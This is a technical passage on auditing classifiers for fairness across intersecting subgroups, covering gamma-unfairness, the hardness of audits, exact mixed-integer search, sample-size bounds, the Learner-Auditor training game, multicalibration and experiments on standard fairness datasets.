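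The proof constructs a classifier that accepts people, with a little noise, in thin alternating stripes along a secret direction in the space of attributes. One subgroup contains everyone beyond a point inside an accepted stripe, and another contains everyone before a slightly later point in the same stripe. The two subgroups cover the whole population and overlap only in a strip where the classifier accepts nearly everyone. Summing their members' deviations from the average acceptance rate counts everyone once, which contributes zero, and the people in the strip a second time, which contributes about half the strip's share of the population. At least one subgroup must therefore have a gamma-unfairness of about a quarter of that share. An efficient auditor that doesn't know the secret direction can't tell these decisions from coin tosses, so it can't even determine whether a mistreated subgroup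 exists. In principle, a designer could deliberately hide a bias this way.

Hsu and colleagues also found an easier case, in which the cut-off always passes through the centre of the population, so every subgroup contains exactly half of it. A polynomial-time algorithm can then get within any fixed tolerance of the worst gamma-unfairness. But the tolerance cannot shrink much as attributes are added. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) proves, under a similar assumption, that with d attributes no polynomial-time algorithm gets within 1/(log d)^(1/2 + c) of the worst value, for any c > 0.

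These theorems describe how running time grows with the number of attributes, so they don't give the running time of an audit with ten or twenty. The results for bell-shaped data also don't establish how hard it is to audit categorical attributes such as race and religion.

### Ordinary learning methods as auditors

People routinely train useful classifiers on problems that are hard in the worst case, and Kearns and colleagues expect the same of auditing. Their equivalence between auditing and learning holds separately for each population, so if logistic regression or a neural network can predict a classifier's decisions on a particular dataset, it can also help to find an unfair subgroup there. The auditor trains the model on protected attributes, with the decisions as labels. The candidate subgroup is the people the model predicts the classifier will reject. The trained rule should define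 a group in the class being audited. A neural network that predicts the decisions well shows that some set of people fares badly, but nobody may be able to describe what they have in common.

Audits of this kind can prove unfairness much more easily than fairness. Anyone can verify a certificate by counting acceptances in the named subgroup, preferably among people whose data the search did not use, however the auditor found that subgroup. If the search finds nothing, the classifier may be fair or the learning method may have been too weak. On the striped classifier, every efficient method would find no unfairness. Kearns and colleagues' software, GerryFair, uses linear regression in place of an ideal learner, and Hsu and colleagues point out that this substitute has no theoretical guarantee.

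### Exact search

An audit that finds no harmed subgroup is stronger evidence of fairness if its search rules out every subgroup in the class. Mixed-integer optimization can do this for subgroups defined by combinations of attribute values. The auditor defines a yes-or-no variable for each attribute value, which records whether the subgroup's description includes it, and another for each person, which must equal 1 exactly when the person fits the description. A general-purpose solver then searches for the subgroup with the most unfairness. It fixes some of the variables, calculates an upper limit on the unfairness that any setting of the others could produce, and discards all of those settings if the limit is below the highest unfairness found so far. When no settings remain, the subgroup with the highest unfairness found is the worst in the sample. The search can take exponential time, so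 it does not contradict the hardness results.

*Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a distance between two populations. Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy is the largest difference between any subgroup's share of one population and its share of the other, where a subgroup is defined by values of some or all of the attributes. In an audit, the two populations can be the people the classifier accepted and those it rejected. In the bank example, Black women are 8% of the accepted applicants and 32% of the rejected ones, a discrepancy of 0.24.

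*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* proves that this discrepancy always equals gamma-unfairness divided by b(1 − b), here 0.06 / 0.25. The divisor is the same for every subgroup, so both measures identify the same subgroup as the worst. But a limit set for one measure has to be converted before it is applied to the other. At an acceptance rate of 10%, for example, a gamma-unfairness of 0.01 corresponds to a discrepancy of 0.11. Searching for the largest discrepancy also avoids the problem of unequal acceptance rates, because it amounts to predicting decisions while giving the accepted and the rejected equal total weight.

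Němeček and colleagues tested the search on ten comparisons from 2018 US census data, such as Californians who earn more than $50,000 against those who earn less, or residents of Hawaii against residents of Maine. The largest problems had more than five billion possible subgroups. In all but 13 runs, the solver proved within the ten-minute limit that it had found the worst subgroup with at least ten people. The 13 exceptions had both many attributes and many records. The toolkit *humancompatible.detect* (2025) includes this search and a test of whether one named subgroup stays within a tolerance.

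In 2026, *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* compared the solver with GerryFair, a heuristic auditor, on samples of 50,000 people from five Californian datasets, treating the recorded outcomes as decisions. Both methods searched linear threshold subgroups, and the solver consistently found ones with notably greater unfairness. GerryFair could therefore report that a classifier is fair when a certificate proves otherwise. The solver started from GerryFair's answer or from a logistic regression, which helped it. It also ran out of time before proving that its linear subgroups were the worst, so even more unfair ones may exist.

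Ten minutes were enough to find the worst subgroup in each sample when subgroups were defined by combinations of attribute values. These subgroups are also easier to act on than linear ones. In a dataset on travel time to work, the worst combination was white women, while the solver's linear subgroup took 18 weights and a cut-off to describe.

Hsu and colleagues caution against treating a solver's failure to find a subgroup as proof of fairness. Commercial solvers gain some of their speed by rounding and by using shortcuts to discard branches, and either can make them miss a solution. For their own method, Hsu and colleagues suggest first testing whether the data meet the conditions for its guarantee. If the data pass and the audit finds no significantly harmed subgroup, the auditor can certify the classifier as fair, but only for the simple subgroups the method covers.

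### How many people an audit needs

An auditor searches only a sample of people, so even a perfect search may find a subgroup that fared badly by chance. The sample size needed depends on the group class's VC dimension, which is the largest number of people that the class's subgroups can split into members and non-members in every possible way. Linear threshold rules on 20 attributes have a VC dimension of 21. Kearns and colleagues proved that a sample roughly proportional to the VC dimension divided by ε² is enough to estimate every subgroup's gamma-unfairness within ε for a fixed classifier. The search can therefore be intractable even when the required sample is modest.

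Němeček and colleagues give an explicit bound for p yes-or-no attributes. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the true discrepancy exceeds the measured one by no more than

4√((2p + ln(2/δ)) / 2N),

where N is the size of the smaller of the two samples. For ten attributes, a margin of 0.05 and 95% confidence, this requires about 78,000 accepted and 78,000 rejected people. For twenty attributes it requires about 142,000 of each, less than twice as many, although the number of subgroups has grown from 59,049 to 3.5 billion. The proof rounds generously, so smaller samples may be enough in practice.

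No sample is large enough for an audit if the class of subgroups contains every possible set of people, because the people a classifier got wrong then always count as a mistreated subgroup. The people it rejected also count as one, because their acceptance rate is 0% even if every decision was correct. Kearns and colleagues compare this to overfitting, because the auditor has described the past decisions instead of finding a pattern that would recur among new applicants.

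Total variation, a common statistical distance, has much the same problem. It is the largest difference, over any union of cells, between the share of accepted applicants and the share of rejected applicants who fall in it. Twenty yes-or-no attributes give about a million cells. If 1,000 applicants are spread evenly over them, almost everyone is alone in their cell, and the measured distance between accepted and rejected applicants is close to its maximum of 1 even if the bank decided by coin toss. Němeček and colleagues note that the sample needed to estimate total variation reliably grows exponentially with the number of attributes.

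### Testing what a search finds

In *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers*, Zhang and Neill (2016) write that their method, bias scan, considers "all possible subgroups". By a subgroup they mean everyone who matches a chosen set of values for each feature, such as everyone aged 18 to 40 in either of two districts, and not an arbitrary list of people. Four features with five values each give about a million subgroups, and a fifth such feature raises the number to about 29 million.

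The scan looks for subgroups whose risk scores are systematically too high or too low. It scores each subgroup by how much better the data fit when its members' predicted odds are all multiplied by the same constant. It finds the best set of values for one feature in linear time while holding the others fixed, then moves on to the next feature, and continues until the score stops improving. The search may stop at a local optimum, as *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* (2023) explains, so the scan restarts from several random points. A later version in *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (2023) searches within a protected class for people whose results differ from what their other recorded characteristics predict.

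Searching so many subgroups risks false alarms, a problem called multiple testing. At a 5% risk of error per test, about 50 of every 1,000 fairly treated subgroups will look mistreated. Zhang and Neill's bias scan includes a correction for this, although Kearns and colleagues criticize them on this point. Zhang and Neill simulate outcomes as if the scores were accurate, repeat the whole search on each simulated dataset, and accept a finding from the real data only if its scan score is higher than nearly all the simulated ones. This limits false alarms, but it cannot show that the scan has found the worst subgroup.

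In ProPublica's COMPAS data, the scan found no racial group whose scores were significantly too high or too low. After adjusting the predictions for prior offences, Zhang and Neill found that 60% of men under 25 reoffended, against a predicted 50%. Another subgroup contained 202 women charged with misdemeanours whose COMPAS scores were 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10. Their predicted rate was 38%, but only 21% reoffended. It is hard to see why women with scores of 4 or 5 should be different, so chance may have shaped this subgroup even though the result was statistically significant (p = 0.035). When Zhang and Neill held out half the data in several datasets, the biases they had found kept their direction in the held-out half but were smaller, as one would expect after picking the most extreme of many results.

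In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) use different standards of proof for two tasks. When flagging subgroups as mistreated, they limit the expected share of false flags, for example to 10%. They applied this method to combinations of race, sex and age in the COMPAS data and flagged nearly every subgroup of defendants under 25 for a false positive rate at least five percentage points above average. When certifying subgroups as well treated, they require a high probability that every certificate is correct, because a false certificate does more harm than a false flag. This guarantee holds in large samples for any class with a finite VC dimension. But the certification method requires finding the most extreme subgroup in many resampled copies of the data, so it faces the same search problem for large classes.

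Certificates also require a lot of data. In one of Cherian and Candès's simulations, the method certified 14.5% of the subgroups that should have been certified when the sample size was 100, and 70.9% when it was 1,600. To flag subgroups in an unlimited class, they suggest using half the data to find a short list of subgroups and the other half to test them. The auditor can then use any search method without invalidating the test.

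Splitting leaves even fewer people in each small subgroup, where standard error estimates are already unreliable. One common method, the bootstrap, repeatedly resamples the data to see how much an estimate varies. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), many resamples of a very small subgroup may contain no accepted people, and the resulting margins of error are often too narrow. It recommends a Bayesian estimate whenever a count is in single digits. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes counting only the part of each subgroup's gap that chance cannot explain. As an auditor defines subgroups more finely, the uncertainty about each gap eventually exceeds the gap, and training a model to close it then means fitting noise.

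## Training methods that search for harmed subgroups

When an auditor names a harmed subgroup, the developer can retrain the classifier to treat that subgroup better, but this may make it treat another subgroup worse. Two methods therefore alternate between searching for harmed subgroups and correcting the model until the search finds no serious violation. Kearns and colleagues train yes-or-no classifiers under a cap on gamma-unfairness, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues correct scores until they are multicalibrated.

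### The Learner and the Auditor

For false positive rates, Kearns and colleagues state the training problem as follows:

minimize the expected error of a classifier drawn from D,
subject to α(g) × β(g, D) ≤ γ for every subgroup g in the group class.

D is a mixture of classifiers, and the system draws one of them at random for each decision. The product α(g) × β(g, D) is g's gamma-unfairness for false positives, with all rates averaged over the draw. Some mixture always satisfies the constraints, because a classifier that rejects everyone has no false positives in any subgroup.

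A random mixture of classifiers can be fair even if none of the classifiers is. Suppose one classifier accepts all the Black men and white women and no one else, and another accepts all the Black women and white men and no one else. Each violates parity as badly as possible, but if the system tosses a fair coin to choose between them, everyone has a 50% chance of acceptance. Mixing also makes the problem a linear program, because the error and the weighted gaps depend linearly on how often the system uses each classifier. The program has finitely many constraints, because even an infinite group class can divide a fixed dataset in only finitely many ways, but there are usually far too many to list.

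Kearns and colleagues therefore recast the problem as a game. A Learner picks classifiers and an Auditor picks subgroups. The Learner wants to minimize its error plus a penalty, and the Auditor wants to maximize the same sum. In the simpler version of the game, each round goes like this:

1. The Auditor examines the mixture of all the classifiers so far and finds the subgroup with the highest gamma-unfairness. If that exceeds γ, the Auditor charges a penalty of C for each unit of excess. Otherwise it charges nothing.
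2. The Learner averages the penalties from all earlier rounds, turns them into a cost for each possible mistake, and trains the classifier with the lowest total cost.
3. The new classifier joins the mixture with the same weight as each of the others.

After the last round, the method outputs the whole mixture of classifiers. The latest classifier alone may be very unfair, since the Learner trained it to compensate for the earlier ones.

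Suppose the Auditor has found too many false positives in a subgroup that contains 20% of the true negatives, and has named it in one round out of ten with a penalty of C = 10. The average penalty is then 1. A false positive now has a cost of 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 inside the subgroup and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 outside it, while a false negative still has a cost of 1. If the Auditor had named the subgroup in every round, a false positive would have a cost of 9 inside and −1 outside, so the Learner would lower its total cost by making false positives outside the subgroup. This can happen because the rule limits only the gap between the subgroup's false positive rate and the overall rate, which the Learner can also close by treating everyone else worse.

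Each player relies on an oracle, a procedure that takes the penalties for answering yes and for answering no for each person and returns the rule with the lowest total penalty. The Learner's oracle searches the classifiers, and the Auditor's searches the subgroups, once for those with too many false positives and once for those with too few. Because auditing is computationally hard in the worst case, no efficient procedure is a perfect oracle for every population.

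If perfect oracles exist and the players reach a point where neither can gain more than ν by changing strategy, the mixture's error is at most 2ν above the lowest error possible under the constraints. No subgroup's gamma-unfairness then exceeds γ by more than (1 + 2ν)/C, so a tight guarantee needs a large C. Kearns and colleagues set C = 10 in their experiment, which makes the bound on the excess at least 0.1, although the limits they tested were all below 0.03. Any closer compliance in the experiment is therefore an empirical result, not guaranteed by the theorem.

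To prove that the game ends in reasonable time, Kearns and colleagues use a version in which the Learner adds random noise to the accumulated costs before minimizing them. With this technique, called Follow the Perturbed Leader, the Learner does almost as well over many rounds as the best single classifier in hindsight. The two players' average strategies then approach an equilibrium, and the number of rounds grows only polynomially. With n people, a target of ν and a failure probability of δ, the algorithm runs for 4√n × ln(2/δ)/ν⁴ rounds. For 2,000 people and ν = δ = 0.05, that is about 106 million rounds, each with many calls to the Learner's oracle.

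The simpler version is called fictitious play, because each player responds to the average of the opponent's past moves as if it were a fixed strategy. It uses no randomness in training and needs only one optimization per player per round. But mathematicians have proved only that it converges in the limit, not how many rounds are enough. Kearns and colleagues still chose this version for their software, and experiments have to test whether it works on real data.

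Agarwal and colleagues had earlier used a similar game that adjusts a separate penalty for every group in every round, which is practical only for a short list of groups. Kearns and colleagues made the game workable for very large classes of subgroups by applying a penalty only for the worst subgroup in each round.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues object that adding subgroups can make a parity rule less fair. In their version of an example from Dwork and colleagues, talented minority students choose engineering and talented majority students choose business. A prediction of success may satisfy parity between the two groups overall. If parity must also hold within each field, it disadvantages well-qualified minority applicants in engineering and well-qualified majority applicants in business. Calibration avoids this problem because it requires accurate scores in each subgroup and lets the scores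 differ between subgroups.

### Correcting scores until they are multicalibrated

A score is α-multicalibrated on a group class if it is α-calibrated on every subgroup in the class. This means that among a subgroup's members who receive any given score v, the average true probability p is within α of v. The full definition exempts up to a fraction α of each subgroup's members.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues measure the error at each score relative to the number of people who have that score. If they measured it relative to the whole population, a lender could game the measure by using thousands of slightly different scores and giving each to only a few people. No single score would then account for a noticeable error, however wrong the scores were.

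The algorithm starts by giving everyone a score of 0.5. It divides the range of scores into narrow intervals and checks each subgroup's members in each interval, skipping combinations that contain too few people. If the members' average score differs too much from the rate at which the outcome occurs among them, the algorithm shifts all their scores by the difference. It repeats this until it finds nothing to correct, then gives everyone in the same interval the same score. A developer can also start from an existing model's scores.

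Suppose 1,000 people all have a score of 0.5. In a subgroup of 200 the true rate is 0.7, and among the other 800 it is 0.45. The overall rate is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.5, so the score is calibrated for the population as a whole. The algorithm checks the subgroup, finds a gap of 0.2 and raises the subgroup's scores to 0.7. The other 800 still have a score of 0.5, but their rate is 0.45, so the score is no longer calibrated overall. A second correction lowers their scores to 0.45. The last column of the table assumes that everyone's true probability equals the rate for their part of the population.

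| Stage | Score of the 200 | Score of the 800 | Mean squared error against true probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.010 |
| After the first correction | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.002 |
| After the second correction | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0 |

The first correction removes 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.008 and the second removes 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.002. With a cut-off of 0.6, a lender would reject all 1,000 people before the corrections and accept the 200 after them. At a tolerance of 0.1, the algorithm would skip the second correction because 0.5 is within 0.1 of 0.45.

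Correcting one subgroup can spoil the calibration of another that overlaps it, but Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the process eventually stops by tracking the mean squared error. Shifting a person's score x by δ reduces the squared error (p − x)² by 2δ(p − x) − δ². If δ is the average of p − x among the people corrected, the average reduction is δ². A correction that affects a share w of the population therefore lowers the mean squared error by w × δ². The algorithm corrects only combinations with a minimum size and a minimum gap, so each correction removes at least a fixed amount of error. The error starts at no more than 0.25 and cannot fall below zero, so the number of corrections is limited.

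The proof's limit on the number of corrections is high, at 800,000 for a tolerance of 0.1, score intervals 0.1 wide and subgroups that each contain at least 5% of the population. This limit doesn't depend on the number of subgroups, but the algorithm still has to search all of them or call a learning method that can find a violation without checking each one.

An algorithm that reuses the same data for every search may also gradually fit the peculiarities of its sample. Each correction changes which people share a score, so later searches depend on earlier results. To limit this risk, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues have the algorithm compare its current average score with the data through a noisy check, a technique from research on data privacy. The check usually confirms only that the score is close enough, and returns a new estimate only when it is not. These results reveal so little about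 the sample that the corrections also hold for people outside it.

Each correction lowers the mean squared error, so multicalibration does not have to reduce accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that, for any collection of models, some α-multicalibrated score has a mean squared error less than 6α above that of the best model in the collection. If multicalibration changes a model's scores a lot, it also makes them more accurate. A cap on gamma-unfairness can reduce accuracy, because it may rule out the most accurate classifier.

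### When ordinary training is enough

Since corrections make a score more accurate, a model that is already as accurate as possible should need none. In *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) work out when this is true. Their auditor is a function c that assigns each person a weight between −1 and 1, based on the person's data and score. The violation is the absolute value of the average of c × (y − f), where y is the outcome (0 or 1) and f is the score.

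Their proof uses a simple lemma, which says that if the violation exceeds some amount, adding a suitable multiple of c to the score lowers the mean squared error by more than the square of that amount. Adding b × c changes the mean squared error by −2b × E[c(y − f)] + b² × E[c²], where E is the average over the population. Since c² is at most 1, choosing b = E[c(y − f)] lowers the error by at least b². For the subgroup of 200 in the earlier example, the violation is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the improvement must be at least 0.0016. The actual improvement was larger, 0.008, because c is zero for the other 800 people, so a larger b works better.

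Suppose a neural network with n nodes produces the score and the auditor is a network with k nodes. Attaching the auditor to the first network adds k + 2 nodes and gives a larger network that applies the auditor's correction itself. If this larger network is much more accurate than any network with n nodes, the original may be the best for its size and still be miscalibrated. But this can happen at only a few sizes, because the lowest achievable error lies between 0 and 1 and never rises as networks grow.

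Błasiok and colleagues derive their theorem from this. For any k and any α > 0, the following holds for all but at most (k + 2)/α network sizes: if a network's mean squared error is within ε of the lowest possible for its size, no auditor with k nodes finds a violation above √(α + ε). With k = 100 and α = ε = 0.00005, the limit on violations is 0.01, and there may be about two million exceptions. Adding a small penalty for each node to the training objective avoids these sizes altogether. Violations are weighted by group size, so a limit of 0.01 still allows the average score of a subgroup with 10% of the population to be wrong by ten percentage points.

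The theorem assumes that training finds a nearly optimal network for the whole population. It does not cover stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, or the errors that come from learning on a sample, and Błasiok and colleagues warn against concluding that fairness requires no extra effort. Its conclusion also fails for some simpler models. For example, the logistic regression with the lowest loss may not even be calibrated overall. The theorem applies only when accuracy is the whole objective, so it would not have protected Black women from the lender who maximized profit under marginal fairness.

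In simulations from *Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026), random forests, which average many decision trees, often had a lower overall error than a linear model but a larger bias within groups. If a linear model includes race and gender, fitting it by least squares makes its errors average zero for men, women, Black people and white people, but not necessarily for combinations of these groups. In the simulated data, being both Black and male adds 0.4 to the outcome beyond the separate effects of race and gender. If the four combinations are equally common and the other variables are independent of them, a linear model without an interaction term predicts 0.1 too little for Black men and white women and 0.1 too much for Black women and white men. The original example of fairness gerrymandering has the same pattern, but here it arises without a fairness rule.

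Ye and Li recommend multicalibration as a final step after training, but find that it can increase a model's overall error when data is limited, because later corrections start to fit noise. In their procedure, the developer fits possible corrections on one part of the data, measures violations on another, and stops when the largest violation falls below a threshold.

### How much data multicalibration needs

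*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) showed that, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, a learner needs to observe about 1/ε³ people to produce a score with multicalibration error at most ε, and that this many are enough. For each group, the paper adds up the gaps between each score and the outcome rate among the group members who receive it, weighting each gap by those members' share of the population. The multicalibration error is the largest total for any group. The original algorithm's guarantee, converted to this measure, required about 1/ε⁷ people.

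Calibration for the population as a whole takes only about 1/ε² people, because the learner can estimate the average outcome and give everyone that score. A fixed number of groups also takes about 1/ε², since the learner can do the same for each combination of group memberships. About 1/ε³ people become necessary once the number of groups grows even slightly as ε shrinks. The proof uses about 1/ε types of people and chooses the groups so that a multicalibrated score must be close to the true probability for most types. Estimating each type's probability to within ε takes about 1/ε² people, which brings the total to about 1/ε³.

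Like gamma-unfairness, this measure gives small groups little weight. To keep a group's average error within ten points, ε has to be 0.01 if the group makes up 10% of the population, but 0.001 if it makes up 1%. The smaller ε raises the worst-case requirement from about a million people to about a billion.

Multicalibration also takes about 1/ε³ rounds to reach an average error of ε when a forecaster makes predictions one at a time and learns each outcome before the next. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that the total error after T rounds must grow at least about as fast as T^(2/3), so the average error per round shrinks no faster than about T^(−1/3). The proof needs only three groups that don't overlap: forecasts well above the true probability, well below it, and close to it. Multicalibration can be slightly harder than plain calibration even when nobody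 belongs to two groups, because these groups prevent a forecaster from letting deliberate errors in opposite directions cancel.

Until June 2026, the methods that needed the least data produced partly random scores. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, point out that two identical people could then get different scores, which also complicates auditing. Fixing the random choices in advance can ruin the calibration. In their example, half the population never has the outcome and the other half always does. People in the first half get a score of 1/3 with probability 2/3 and 2/3 otherwise, and people in the second half get the reverse. A third of those who score 1/3 then have the outcome, as do two thirds of those who score 2/3, so the scores are calibrated. But if everyone in the same half must get the same one of these two scores, the calibration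 error is at least 1/6.

Noarov and Roth solve the problem by first estimating a range for the true probability of each type of person, which is narrow for common types and wide for rare ones. The algorithm may choose only scores near that range. Fixing the random choice then changes little for common types, and for rare types the changes largely cancel out. The resulting fixed score needs data on about (1/ε + log |G|)/ε² people, where |G| is the number of groups, so adding many groups requires little extra data.

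These methods still have to go through the groups one by one, which is impossible for the largest classes. Okoroafor gives an algorithm that instead uses an oracle like the Auditor's and needs about d/ε³ people, where d is the VC dimension of the group class. Earlier oracle-based methods needed about 1/ε⁷ or more. For d = 100 and ε = 0.01, Okoroafor's algorithm needs about 100 million people, while a learner that can check every group needs about two million. Okoroafor proves that when d is at least about 1/ε, no algorithm that makes a polynomial number of oracle calls can work with substantially fewer people.

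Checking someone else's score can be harder still. A score may be too high for a group at some values and too low at others, and the multicalibration error adds up the sizes of these gaps regardless of direction. An oracle that finds the worst group needs the direction of the gap at each value as input, and m values give 2^m combinations. Okoroafor proves that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can closely approximate the error for some classes, although the oracle's task takes only linear time. For these classes, a developer can efficiently learn a multicalibrated score even though a regulator can't efficiently measure how far a given score is from being multicalibrated.

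The regulator could instead test for swap multicalibration, a stricter rule, by searching for the worst group separately at each score value. The direction at one value then no longer affects the search at another. Okoroafor shows that 2m oracle calls are enough to estimate the swap error. Since this error is never smaller than the ordinary error, the regulator can pass a score if the estimate is low, but a high estimate doesn't prove that the score fails the ordinary rule. The estimate also needs more data, about md/ε² people instead of (d + m)/ε².

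Calibrated multiaccuracy is a weaker rule that needs less data to satisfy. It requires a score to be calibrated for the population as a whole and correct on average within each group. *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (Lu, Noarov and Roth, November 2026) works out how much data it needs. The table gives the main term for each rule when the number of groups is modest. It leaves out constant and logarithmic factors, so the figures are useful only for comparison.

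| Rule | Main term | At ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration overall | 1/ε² | 10,000 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, partly random scores | 1/ε^(5/2) | 100,000 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, fixed scores | 1/ε^(8/3) | 215,000 |
| Multicalibration | 1/ε³ | 1,000,000 |

The weaker rule, calibrated multiaccuracy, still allows arbitrary scores within a group. Suppose all 100 members of a group have a 50% chance of repaying a loan, but the lender gives half of them a score of 0.3 and the other half 0.7. Outside the group, 50 people with a 10% chance also get 0.3, and 50 people with a 90% chance get 0.7. Of the 100 people who score 0.3, 30 are expected to repay, and of the 100 who score 0.7, 70 are. The average score is also correct both inside and outside the group. These scores satisfy calibrated multiaccuracy exactly, but multicalibration would forbid them. With a cut-off of 0.5, the lender rejects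 half the group even though all its members are equally likely to repay.

Predicting more than an average requires data from more people. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) studies scores that report several linked properties of an outcome. The number of people needed grows as 1/ε⁴ in its examples with two levels and as 1/ε⁵ in its example with three.

Much of the interest in these rules comes from omniprediction rather than fairness. An omnipredictor is a single score for users with different losses, such as lenders who lose different amounts from a default. Each user can turn the score into decisions that are nearly as good, by that user's own measure of loss, as those of the best rule in some benchmark class. Multicalibration is enough to guarantee this for a wide family of losses, but Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026), in *Multigroup Fairness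 and Omniprediction*, prove that it isn't necessary. They start with an omnipredictor whose scores are often far from the truth and correct only the errors in one direction. This cannot make any user's decisions worse, so the score remains an omnipredictor, but its average is now at least 25 points away from the average outcome. A score that leads to good decisions for many users may therefore still be inaccurate for whole groups. A stricter condition requires that outcomes simulated from the score give nearly the same comparison with each benchmark rule as real outcomes do. Meeting that condition does require a form of calibrated multiaccuracy.

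### The group class as a specification

Someone has to choose the group class, and the guarantees cover only the subgroups in it. Kearns and colleagues define subgroups by protected attributes. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues allow any recorded feature, so their class can include groups such as people with steady jobs in a poor neighbourhood. Either class is still a specification, like a list of four groups, but it leaves much less room for disparities. When Black women are a quarter of the population, marginal fairness allows their acceptance rate to be 50 percentage points below the overall rate. If the class includes them, a cap of γ = 0.01 reduces the permitted gap to 4 points.

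The unfairness that a constraint still permits depends on how the class describes people. The earlier classifier that accepts people exactly when an even number of their ten attributes are "yes" violates parity only in the 1,024 full combinations. Each of these contains about 0.1% of the population, so its gamma-unfairness is about 0.0005. The classifier therefore passes at γ = 0.01 even though the class contains all 59,049 groups. If the class also contained the set of people with an even number of "yes" attributes, that set's gamma-unfairness would be 0.25. A developer is unlikely to produce this classifier by accident, but it shows that a very long list of groups can still omit an unfairly treated group that makes up half the population.

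For multicalibration, Ye and Li show that the finished score is calibrated on the functions that repeated corrections can build up or approximate. This collection may be much richer than the original class, but the choice of class still determines it, and no correction can use a feature that the data lack. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the extreme case in which membership in a community is the only recorded attribute. The mortgage lender that scored everyone in the community at 0.26 would then satisfy multicalibration, and the 20 people likely to repay would still get no loans. If the data included a feature that identifies them, such as steady employment, multicalibration would require the lender to score them accurately, provided the class uses that feature and the sample contains enough people like them.

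Both guarantees also take the recorded outcomes as given, except when the guarantee is statistical parity, which doesn't use outcomes. Whether an accurate score is fair depends on what it predicts. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of Tay-Sachs disease, which is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. Lowering their risk scores to equalize error rates would deprive them of a useful warning. Multicalibration instead requires accurate predictions for them and for everyone else. In lending, however, members of a group may be less likely to repay because past discrimination has lowered their salaries. A multicalibrated score would predict this accurately, and a lender who relied on it would continue to turn them away.

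## Experiments on standard fairness datasets

Fairness gerrymandering can arise in ordinary training without anyone intending it. In 2018, Kearns and colleagues tested experimentally whether the problem was "only a theoretical curiosity". On three of the four datasets, classifiers trained to be fair on each attribute separately remained much less fair to subgroups than they could have been. Later experiments on calibration looked more reassuring. For a short list of groups, ordinary training often produced scores that special methods could hardly improve.

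### Marginal and subgroup training on four datasets

Kearns and colleagues used two methods to train linear classifiers, which apply a threshold rule to all the recorded features. The marginal method, from Agarwal and colleagues, limited differences in false positive rates between groups defined by one attribute at a time. The subgroup method, the game between a Learner and an Auditor, limited gamma-unfairness on every subgroup that a linear threshold rule can pick out from the protected attributes. Kearns and colleagues then used the Auditor to measure how unfair both kinds of classifier were to subgroups.

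| Dataset | Records | Prediction | Protected attributes | Effect of marginal training on subgroup unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | High violent crime | 18, on race | Fell, but much less than with subgroup training |
| Law School | 2,053 | Passing the bar exam | 4: race, income, age, gender | Fell almost as far as with subgroup training |
| Adult | 2,021 | Income of $50,000 or more | 3: age, race, gender | Fell, but much less than with subgroup training |
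| Student | 396 | Course performance | 5, including age, gender and alcohol use | No consistent effect |

On Communities and Crime, a classifier trained only for accuracy had an error rate of 12% and a gamma-unfairness of 0.026. For a subgroup whose negative-labeled members make up 10% of all communities, 0.026 means a gap of 26 percentage points in false positive rates. The invented classifier that accepts only Black men and white women would score 0.0625. Subgroup training brought gamma-unfairness below 0.005, or less than five points for a subgroup of that size, while the error rate rose to 16%, about 80 more mistakes among the 1,994 communities. The first reductions in unfairness raised the error rate only slightly, but later ones raised it more.

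Marginal training was nearly enough on only one dataset, Law School. Law School has few protected attributes, but Adult has even fewer, and marginal training left a large gap there, so having few attributes does not by itself prevent the problem. Marginal training may have worked better on Law School because race, income, age and gender interact only weakly in that data. The proofs suggest this explanation, but Kearns and colleagues did not test it.

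On every dataset except Student, tightening the marginal constraints also reduced subgroup unfairness, but by less than subgroup training did. The result was worse in the constructed lender example, where marginal fairness moved the four cells further from the overall rate.

On the Student dataset, subgroup training reduced measured gamma-unfairness to zero and raised error by about two percentage points. Marginal training got no lower than 0.002 and raised error by more than three points. These differences are too small to mean much. If a classifier mislabeled a random fifth of about 200 negative examples as positive, a subgroup containing half of those 200 examples would typically show a gamma-unfairness of about 0.007 by chance.

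All of these results come from the classifiers' training data. Kearns and colleagues treated each dataset as the whole population to study how the algorithm behaves, and they left tests on new data for later. The results therefore show that a marginal rule permits subgroup unfairness on real records and that ordinary optimization produces it. They are weaker evidence of how large the gaps would be among new people.

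### How far to trust the Auditor

The Learner and the Auditor both used linear regression in place of the perfect searches that the method's guarantee assumes. On Law School, training settled within thousands of rounds, and Communities and Crime behaved similarly. On Adult, the error rate was still swinging up and down after about 180,000 rounds, and a stricter limit on unfairness did not reliably produce a higher error rate. Kearns and colleagues compared the models from every round and every limit and kept those with the best combinations of error and unfairness. A developer can do the same, but can't set a limit in advance and expect the model from the last round to meet it with the lowest possible error.

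In a few cases, a model trained for marginal fairness was slightly better than the subgroup method's best models on both accuracy and subgroup fairness. This could not happen with perfect searches, because the subgroup method would have found a model at least as good.

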